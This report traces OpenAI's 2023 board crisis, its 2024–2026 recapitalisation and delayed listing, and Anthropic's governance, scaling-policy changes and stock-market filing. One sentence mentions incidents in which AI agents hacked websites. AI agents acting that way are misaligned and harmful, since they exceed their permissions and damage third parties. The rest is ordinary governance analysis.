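Employees had a great deal of money at stake in a tender offer, an arranged sale of their shares, that the venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead. The offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that employees could sell up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Selling $1 billion would have brought them about $1.3 million each on average. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that, after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell expected no sale, or one at a lower price.

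Microsoft estimated that hiring the staff and compensating them for the equity they would lose would cost about $25 billion, or $29 billion if it also paid for Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure averages roughly $32 million per employee, although a few people held much of the equity.

| Outcome | Employees' equity | Who would control their work |
|---|---|---|
| They stay and Altman does not return | Sale in doubt, shares probably worth less | The existing nonprofit board |
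| They follow Altman to Microsoft | Microsoft prepares to replace it | Microsoft |
| Altman returns | Sale goes ahead at $86 billion | A nonprofit board with new directors |

Only the first outcome, which the directors wanted, was likely to cost employees much money. It is unclear how many employees knew on Monday what Microsoft was prepared to pay, but they could see that it was offering jobs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) confirms that the share sale closed at the original valuation after Altman returned.

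Money can't be the whole explanation. Employees were already threatening to resign on Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anything, and those who left that night risked losing their unvested shares. Many of them were evidently loyal to Altman and Brockman. Sutskever had badly misjudged this loyalty, and had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

Not all of the signatures reflected that loyalty, however. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy and preparation for AGI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. She was trying to preserve the nonprofit's influence, even though that meant bringing back the man its board had dismissed. Others may have signed because refusing would have been conspicuous once most of the company had signed.

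The directors made it easy for employees to side with Altman. They decided without hearing his or Brockman's account. On Sunday they wrote that his "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no details. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say, "There's been an evil coup." Nadella said he could not get a clear explanation from the board either. He called the affair "amateur city" and suspected jealousy. In their letter, employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

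Toner puts some of the blame on Murati. In testimony quoted in Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Toner said that Murati was watching which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati could have told employees that her complaints had helped persuade the board, and they would probably have listened. But the directors had given her less than a day to prepare and had apparently not made sure that she would defend their decision. A fuller explanation would have helped the directors, though perhaps not enough, because employees would have seen several of the incidents as ordinary management failings.

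Microsoft's offer did the most to change the outcome. On Monday the directors were still willing to find out whether employees would quit. Without the offer, many might have stayed, and the rest would have gone to different companies. An investor quoted in the Irish Times said rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff, and the head of Salesforce offered to match researchers' pay. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to "go to our competition". Murati asked him to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon". Microsoft could keep the team together and already had the computers and broad rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the lab.

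Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also undermined the directors' reason for holding out. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever. A charity that exists to make AGI safe should be willing to lose its company if the company has become dangerous. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same work with no nonprofit above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they weighed how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. She added that it made the staff's threat to leave more credible and gave Altman much more leverage.

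Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). Nadella may well be right, since he did not need to demand it. He had promised to back Altman at either company, and the directors could choose only whether Altman would work under a nonprofit board or under Microsoft.

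## OpenAI's recapitalisation and preparation for a stock listing, 2024–2026

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the company and investors' returns were still capped. The next investors offered far more money than earlier ones, but they wanted OpenAI to change its structure by a fixed date. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped the plan under pressure from two state attorneys general. In October 2025 it gave the investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

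### Deadlines in the financing terms

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, investors could ask for their money back or convert it into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A company does not normally have to repay money it raises by selling equity. OpenAI was losing money and would have spent much of the $6.6 billion by October 2026, so it would probably have needed new investors to repay the earlier ones.

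SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set an earlier deadline for a larger sum. On 1 April 2025 it announced an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, of which it planned for other investors to provide $10 billion. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That $20 billion reduction would be about three times what OpenAI had raised the previous October.

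The deadlines made it expensive for OpenAI to abandon or delay the change, but they don't show who first wanted it. OpenAI had published a restructuring plan before SoftBank set its condition.

### The plan to separate the nonprofit

OpenAI announced that plan on 27 December 2024. Its for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the company and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business* (Ghaffary, 2024) described the result as a more conventional money-making corporation alongside a nonprofit arm.

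OpenAI (2024) gave competition as the main reason for changing its structure. It said that other companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that investors who supplied money on that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Fortune (2024) noted that under the old terms, investors would have received none of the financial benefits of AGI itself because of how OpenAI would license it.

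This is a good argument for ordinary shares but a weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control, since investors often buy shares that carry little power. Investors who had watched the board dismiss Altman may well have wanted it to lose its power over the company, though OpenAI did not say so. OpenAI complained that the old structure made it hard for the nonprofit to "do more than control the for-profit", which is odd because controlling the company was the nonprofit's main way of influencing how anyone built AGI.

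### The objections and Musk's bid

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in OpenAI's plan to adopt a public benefit model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he worried that a well-funded nonprofit doing charitable work elsewhere would leave the company free to operate as a normal business. He also wanted to know how voting power would be divided.

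Another former employee, Page Hedley, helped organise a campaign called Not For Private Gain, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. The campaign argued that control over AGI was so central to the charity's purpose that giving it up would violate that purpose, and that no payment could make up for the loss. Dozens of California charities and foundations also asked their attorney general to intervene, many of them worried that the nonprofit might not get a fair price.

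On 10 February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI, which made the question of price harder to avoid. The board rejected the offer four days later. Under OpenAI's own plan, the nonprofit's stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts that at 9–19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. If the directors had given up control for $30 billion, they would have had to explain why they had refused more than three times as much.

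OpenAI's directors had a good explanation for rejecting Musk's bid. He owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, and a sale would have given him the control that the other founders had refused him in 2017. A charity does not have to sell to the highest bidder if the buyer might harm its mission. But whether or not Musk expected to win, his bid made a low valuation of the nonprofit's stake difficult to defend.

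### What the attorneys general required

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California (OpenAI, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. The critics had been writing to both offices for months, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the officials.

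The attorneys general were in a much stronger position than Musk, who had to prove that his donations had created a charitable trust. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI meant "all of humanity". Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced its funding round, and had hired her own financial adviser. SoftBank's deadline of the end of 2025 probably helped her too, because even a lawsuit that OpenAI won could have lasted beyond it.

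California also had reasons to settle. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed that October, Bonta and OpenAI noted that the company brought the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets and put safety first, and that it would not oppose the plan in court.

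The main conditions, and their limits, were as follows.

| Subject | What the attorneys general required | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Only the nonprofit's board appoints them, and it can remove them | Lasts only while the nonprofit keeps its special "Class N" shares, which its board may choose to give up |
| Safety and security decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Other decisions, such as lobbying, follow the ordinary PBC rules |
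| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow | A resolution of September 2024, which OpenAI has apparently not published, defines its authority |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one other director serve only on the nonprofit's board | Everyone else can serve on both boards |
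| State oversight | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission; regular meetings; annual public reports | Notice is not a veto, so the state might have to sue |

The nonprofit must also approve any sale of the company and most new shares with votes in director elections. Without the rule on new shares, OpenAI could have left the nonprofit's special shares in place but made them useless by issuing other voting shares.

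### The structure of October 2025

OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. The first two columns below come from OpenAI's *Our structure*. The values are calculated from its estimate that the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company.

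| Owner | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former staff, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation appoints the company's directors through its Class N shares, so it keeps this power however small its stake becomes. It can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can do so too, by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

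If every share carries one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation held 74% of the votes in October 2025. Removing a director the Foundation wanted to keep would have required about nine-tenths of those votes. The company's board then had seven members, so these shareholders could have removed two in a year, and the Foundation would have chosen the replacements. Shareholders could use this power to punish a director for being too cautious, but it would be a slow way to take over the company.

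Dilution will make such a vote easier. Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion. If that figure included all the new money, the Foundation's stake fell to roughly 22%.

In the March round, investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI even though a nonprofit appoints its directors. The company evidently did not have to end nonprofit control, as it had originally planned, to raise money on that scale. But it had already removed the cap on returns, and investors may have cared much more about that.

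### What ending the cap changed

Under the 2019 cap, a $10 million investment in OpenAI's first round could return at most $1 billion. If the stake earns $5 billion, the investor now keeps all of it, including the $4 billion that would have gone to the nonprofit.

Later investors had much lower caps, so removing them helped those investors sooner. When OpenAI removed the cap, Microsoft's stake was already valued at about $135 billion, well above the $92 billion return that Microsoft had projected in 2023. Although this was a paper value and Microsoft's cap was due to rise each year, the company had a clear reason to want the cap removed.

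In return, the nonprofit got a larger share of the equity. Not For Private Gain cites reporting from 2023 that the nonprofit previously had about 2%, besides its right to profits above the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed all the caps, so outsiders cannot say exactly how good the exchange was for the nonprofit, but it depends partly on how much the company eventually pays out. Suppose investors and staff could together have received at most $1 trillion under the old terms. If the company pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets about $130 billion under the new terms, compared with about $10 billion under the old ones. If it pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The old terms become better for the nonprofit once total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

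The nonprofit is therefore better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, and worse off if AGI is as valuable as the founders expected when they designed the cap. A warrant (a right to further shares) covers part of that loss by giving the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares this would be.

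Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed over caution. This seems a little overstated, because the payment depends on the share price after 15 years, which a rushed release might well lower. But the Foundation now has a large financial interest in the growth of the company whose safety it oversees.

In his May 2025 letter to employees, Altman gave a different reason for ending the cap, writing that it had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition limits how much any one company can earn, which makes a cap less important, but it also means that keeping the cap would have cost investors little. They would have cared about removing it only if they thought OpenAI might earn enough to reach it, or if they could get uncapped shares in its competitors. The second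 explanation is quite likely, since Altman noted in the same letter that Anthropic and xAI were already PBCs.

### The wording of the mission

OpenAI also changed how it described its purpose. In 2015 its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its tax filing for 2023 kept that phrase and described AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its filing for 2024, OpenAI dropped both the phrase about financial return and the word "safely", and stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

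OpenAI says it adopted the mission wording without "safely" in 2019, along with a plan to achieve the mission mainly "by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits". Critics made much of the omission when the wording appeared in a later tax return, which brought OpenAI's filings into line with what it had been saying in public for years. OpenAI explains that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This is fair on safety, but the promise about financial return had become untrue once OpenAI took on investors, and dropping it was a real change.

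OpenAI's interpretation of its mission may matter more than the wording. In December 2024 the company wrote that it had come to see the mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Five months later, Altman described providing ChatGPT to its many users as one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety. If selling a popular product fulfils the mission, that rule restrains them much less than it seems to.

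The attorneys general partly dealt with this by tying the mission to OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which includes the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. Under both states' terms, the company is to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and under California's agreement the company will also publish them. Not For Private Gain welcomed the condition but noted that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have bound the company directly.

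### Preparing to list

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft S-1, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had announced a similar step a week earlier. In May, a jury had rejected Musk's lawsuit because he filed it too late, which removed the risk that a court would undo the recapitalisation just before a listing.

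The argument for listing was mostly about compute. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview reported by ABC News (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026) that public markets are much bigger than private ones, "if you believe compute is a competitive advantage". She also thought the scrutiny public companies face would give OpenAI more credibility. Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst, told the Associated Press (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026) that OpenAI seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic but "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs.

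OpenAI said it was waiting because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", but did not say which ones. Within three weeks, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him as saying it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", after a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked websites. He added that OpenAI did not feel pressure to list. A company that might have to slow down or pause its work has good reason not to take on public shareholders at that point. But OpenAI was already considering a delay in June, reportedly because of its valuation and the sharp fall in SpaceX's shares after SpaceX listed. Safety may have strengthened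 the case for waiting, but it was probably not the original reason.

OpenAI then had trouble raising money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, later cutting this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because too few investors were interested, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In a Financial Times report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, one financial adviser said none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

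Investors still had some confidence in OpenAI, since the $1.25 trillion valuation was 47% higher than the one in March. But $11 billion is a small fraction of the March commitments. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. If private investors stay reluctant, it may find it harder to put safety ahead of a listing a second time.

### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the company follow its values. The legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) also argue, in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, that the Foundation controls the company "in form", but in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder.

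An episode that Weissman overlooks supports his conclusion. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board tried to impose its judgement on the company by dismissing its chief executive. The board had full legal authority, but it had to reverse the decision within five days.

The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem. At the time of the recapitalisation, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that nearly everyone voting on whether the Foundation should dismiss the company's directors is one of those directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the directors largely defer to Altman. Any other Foundation director who joined Kolter on the safety committee would also have been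 responsible for the company's business. California requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties, but training cannot remove the conflict of interest.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) defends the structure on OpenAI's behalf as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". He can point to two powers that are unusual for any company: the Foundation can replace directors at any time, and its committee can stop a release. The attorneys general can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its conditions, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes. The public has no comparable protection against an ordinary public benefit corporation.

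Altman defended the arrangement in September 2026 when explaining why the listing was delayed. He said OpenAI had put up with an "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business". The delay is a poor example of such a decision, because OpenAI also had financial reasons to wait and nobody reported that the Foundation had overruled the company. OpenAI has not cited any release that the safety committee stopped against management's wishes.

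The nonprofit has real powers, much greater than it would have had under the December 2024 plan, but the critics are right that its board is badly placed to use them. A second director was due to leave the company's board by late October 2026, after which only two members of the Foundation's board would have no duty to the company's shareholders. The board had three such directors in 2023, and they still needed Sutskever's vote to act.

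## Anthropic from its split with OpenAI to its stock-market filing, 2020–2026

Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI when it took its first billion dollars from Microsoft, and they left at the end of 2020. Their new company gave its investors few votes, and later gave outsiders with no financial stake the right to choose most of its directors. Anthropic has kept its legal form while raising far more money than OpenAI had raised by the time they left. But in 2026 it dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind, and it gave its founders a majority of the shareholder vote before listing in November.

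### Why the founders left OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 29 December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. It said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The company expressed support for them and mentioned no disagreement.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that while building the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group at OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more compute, but that labs also had to work on making them safe. Neither belief explains why the group had to leave, because Sutskever had been arguing for scale since 2017 and OpenAI had its own safety researchers. But Amodei added that the group's members trusted one another, which suggests that they trusted OpenAI's other leaders less.

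In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied that he and his colleagues had left OpenAI over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked selling AI, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said the dispute was about how to do such things. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

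This fits his quarrel with Altman in 2019, which was about Altman's honesty as well as Microsoft's power to block mergers. OpenAI's need for capital gave Microsoft that power, but distrust seems to have been a bigger reason for the group to leave, since leaving meant starting again with no money.

The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* lists seven founders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who became president. An eighth cofounder, Ben Mann, has no part in the founders' voting arrangement, but the company says "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

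### The argument for being at the frontier

Anthropic explained why it was building powerful models in a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. It expected the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without such systems could not study those problems. Some safety techniques also work only on large models. In one, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles, which weak models do badly.

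The founders' second argument was that a leading model would give Anthropic influence over other developers, whom they expected to build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic existed. A lab with a leading model could show customers and governments that safety measures are practical, and its competitors might then have to copy them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Competitors would have little reason to listen to the same recommendations from a lab with a mediocre model.

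The obvious objection is that another strong competitor makes every lab hurry. In 2015, Altman had used much the same reasoning as Anthropic's to propose a rival to Google, and that rival, OpenAI, had set off the commercial race that Anthropic now worried about. Anthropic was also competing with other labs for the same investors, and it was less restrained with them in private than it was in public. In a 2023 pitch obtained by TechCrunch, it predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Investors who believed this would want to fund whichever lab could move fastest.

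Anthropic acknowledged the danger in its essay but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As evidence of its own restraint, it noted that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until competitors had comparable products. Anthropic did not start the chatbot race, but because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, holding Claude back delayed the race by months at most.

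OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, which is some evidence for the race to the top. But Altman pointed to Anthropic's corporate form when he defended ending OpenAI's profit cap, which is evidence for the objection. Anthropic's example may have loosened competitors' financing terms as well as improving their safety policies.

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the company's filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, and it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Many safety researchers regard having AI improve AI as the most dangerous thing a lab can do. The argument for being at the frontier has no obvious stopping point, because a lab can justify each step that keeps it in front by the influence that being in front gives it.

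### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a Delaware public benefit corporation from the start, so it had no charitable assets to move into a company and no donors who could accuse it of betraying them. How well its directors fulfil their duty to weigh a public purpose depends on who they are, so the founders designed a body to choose them.

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits but lets the Trust elect and remove directors. The number of directors it could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised more money, until the Trust elected a majority.

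Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment and said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change it or its powers without the trustees' consent, but did not give the percentages in the announcement. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was secret. Four days before the company filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, also described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

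The Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. It filled the fourth seat on 14 April with Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. But Jay Kreps, whom it had chosen earlier, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in October. Directors chosen by the Trust therefore held a majority for at most seven weeks between February and October.

As long as the Trust left the seat empty, the board had six directors, three from each side, and its votes could tie. The company's rules at the time let Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie, so his side could win any even split unless he had a conflict of interest. That exception presumably would have stopped him from using the rule to save his own job, but a tied vote to dismiss him would have failed anyway.

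The Trust's most important power is probably choosing directors. Accounts differ on what else it can do. Bilanz reports that it can block important decisions. According to loops, the company had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that it could act through its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the company's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

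The trustees have also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who left in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four in office in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, although the company's prospectus lists it first among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees might well notice a dishonest executive, but they would find it harder to tell whether a model was too dangerous to train, and would have to rely on advice, much of it from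 the company.

### Investors without votes

Anthropic's first large backer was Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which invested about $500 million. Amodei has said he saw enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud, which left Anthropic with an embarrassing shareholder who had no formal role in its governance.

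*Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a site for trading private shares, puts FTX's stake in Anthropic at roughly 8% and says that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold it in 2024 for $884 million. That figure covers only the first of two sales, and the second brought in about $450 million. The largest buyer in the first sale was an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, while Anthropic reportedly refused Saudi money on national security grounds.

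Amazon and Google supplied much larger sums, along with the computers on which Anthropic trains its models. Augment puts Amazon's total commitments at up to $33 billion. Neither company has a seat on Anthropic's board, and their shares carry no votes on general matters. Anthropic could avoid giving them a veto like Microsoft's at OpenAI partly because it had two rich suppliers competing with each other, and partly because its founders had seen the effects of Microsoft's veto.

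Investors did have some say as a group, because those who held voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi. According to loops, earlier versions of the company's certificate required certain decisions to be approved by either that director or 61% of the board, which meant five of seven. The investors' director could therefore make such decisions harder to pass, but could not block one that five other directors supported.

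Taking Gulf money was harder to justify, because Amodei had argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that it was "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without access to that capital. He admitted that this would enrich dictators and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

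The memo is unusually good evidence because Amodei was writing for his own staff and conceding a point against himself. He expected that investors without votes could still gain "soft power", because a company that hopes for their money in the next round will hesitate to offend them. He proposed taking as much as Anthropic could get without further concessions, and refusing if investors asked for more. He had opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, and blamed the lack of a central authority for a race to the bottom among AI companies.

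Qatar's sovereign fund joined a funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead another in February 2026. Nobody has reported that either fund received a board seat or changed a decision. But competition had changed which investors Anthropic would accept. It turned away Saudi money in 2024, when it needed less, and a year later its chief executive argued that refusing investment on principle was too costly.

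### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much damage they could do and set safeguards for each level. For instance, a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon needed better protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build such a model before it had the safeguards.

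Anthropic meant this to make commercial success depend on safety work. Researchers who wanted to train the next model would have to help finish the safeguards first. The company also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies and that governments would eventually make them law.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What competitors could change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | When its models outran the required safeguards | It could loosen the limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe |
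| October 2024 | When it could not put the required safeguards in place | It might lower them if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection |
| February 2026 | When it considered itself the leader of the race and the risk of catastrophe significant | Many of the strictest measures became recommendations for the whole industry |

The second version already weakened the promise considerably. In a footnote that few people seem to have noticed, Anthropic reasoned that if another developer was creating the danger anyway, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

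Anthropic moved this reasoning to the introduction in the third version, of 24 February 2026. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

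Besides citing its competitors, Anthropic said that governments had been slow to act and that it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. Protecting a model against the best state-sponsored hackers, for example, probably requires government help. In place of the old commitment, the company promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, a published list of safety goals and, in some cases, outside review.

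A lab that pauses alone gives up influence and revenue, and if its rivals are close behind, the world gains a few months at best. This argument is sound, but it does not by itself explain the revision, because it was just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic had several competitors and made the promise anyway. Anthropic had hoped then that others would make binding promises too, but they published weaker ones, and its expectations changed. The promise had also become much more expensive to keep. Twelve days before the revision, Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round. Nobody has reported that investors asked for the change, though their interests may have influenced it without a request.

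The new condition also gives less protection than it appears to, because Anthropic must judge both that it leads the race and that the danger is significant. Leads among frontier labs are short and hard to measure, so a company can nearly always find some way in which a rival is ahead. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did in November 2026, when Amodei delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the 2023 policy was meant to make the company wait even when it would rather not.

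### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and it filed the document publicly on 26 October. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel". The company has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other holders | Yes | Together, 49.9% of the general vote |
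| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only certain limited matters |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new Class F shares were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

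The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. Their combined shares are roughly 9% of the company after the offering. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting Class F. In the filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

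The new arrangement also moved a seat on the board.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The Trust | The Trust |
| Two (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | Common stockholders | The general vote, where the founders have a majority |
| One | Holders of voting preferred stock | The general vote, where the founders have a majority |

Anthropic's investors lost the only director they could choose, and the founders gained one. The founders took three of the seven seats, compared with the four of seven Musk had wanted at OpenAI, and left the other four to people who own no stock. That is a real concession, though the founders kept several ways of defending themselves.

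Most importantly, they can overrule the Trust if the employees agree, according to Mowshowitz, who read the filing in full. Class E exists for limited votes like this one. OpenAI's staff overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, but they also have a formal vote. That vote protects the company against foolish decisions by the trustees, but employees who own valuable stock would be voting on whether to keep a body that might have to reduce its value.

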